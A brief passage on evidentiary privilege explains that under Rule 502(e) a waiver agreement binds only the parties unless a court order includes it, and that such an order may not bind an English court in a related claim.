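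The parties can also sign their own agreement about waiver, but under Rule 502(e) it binds only them unless a court includes it in an order. Even a court's order has no force abroad, so if the rival brought a related claim in London, an English judge could decide independently whether the manufacturer had kept its privilege.
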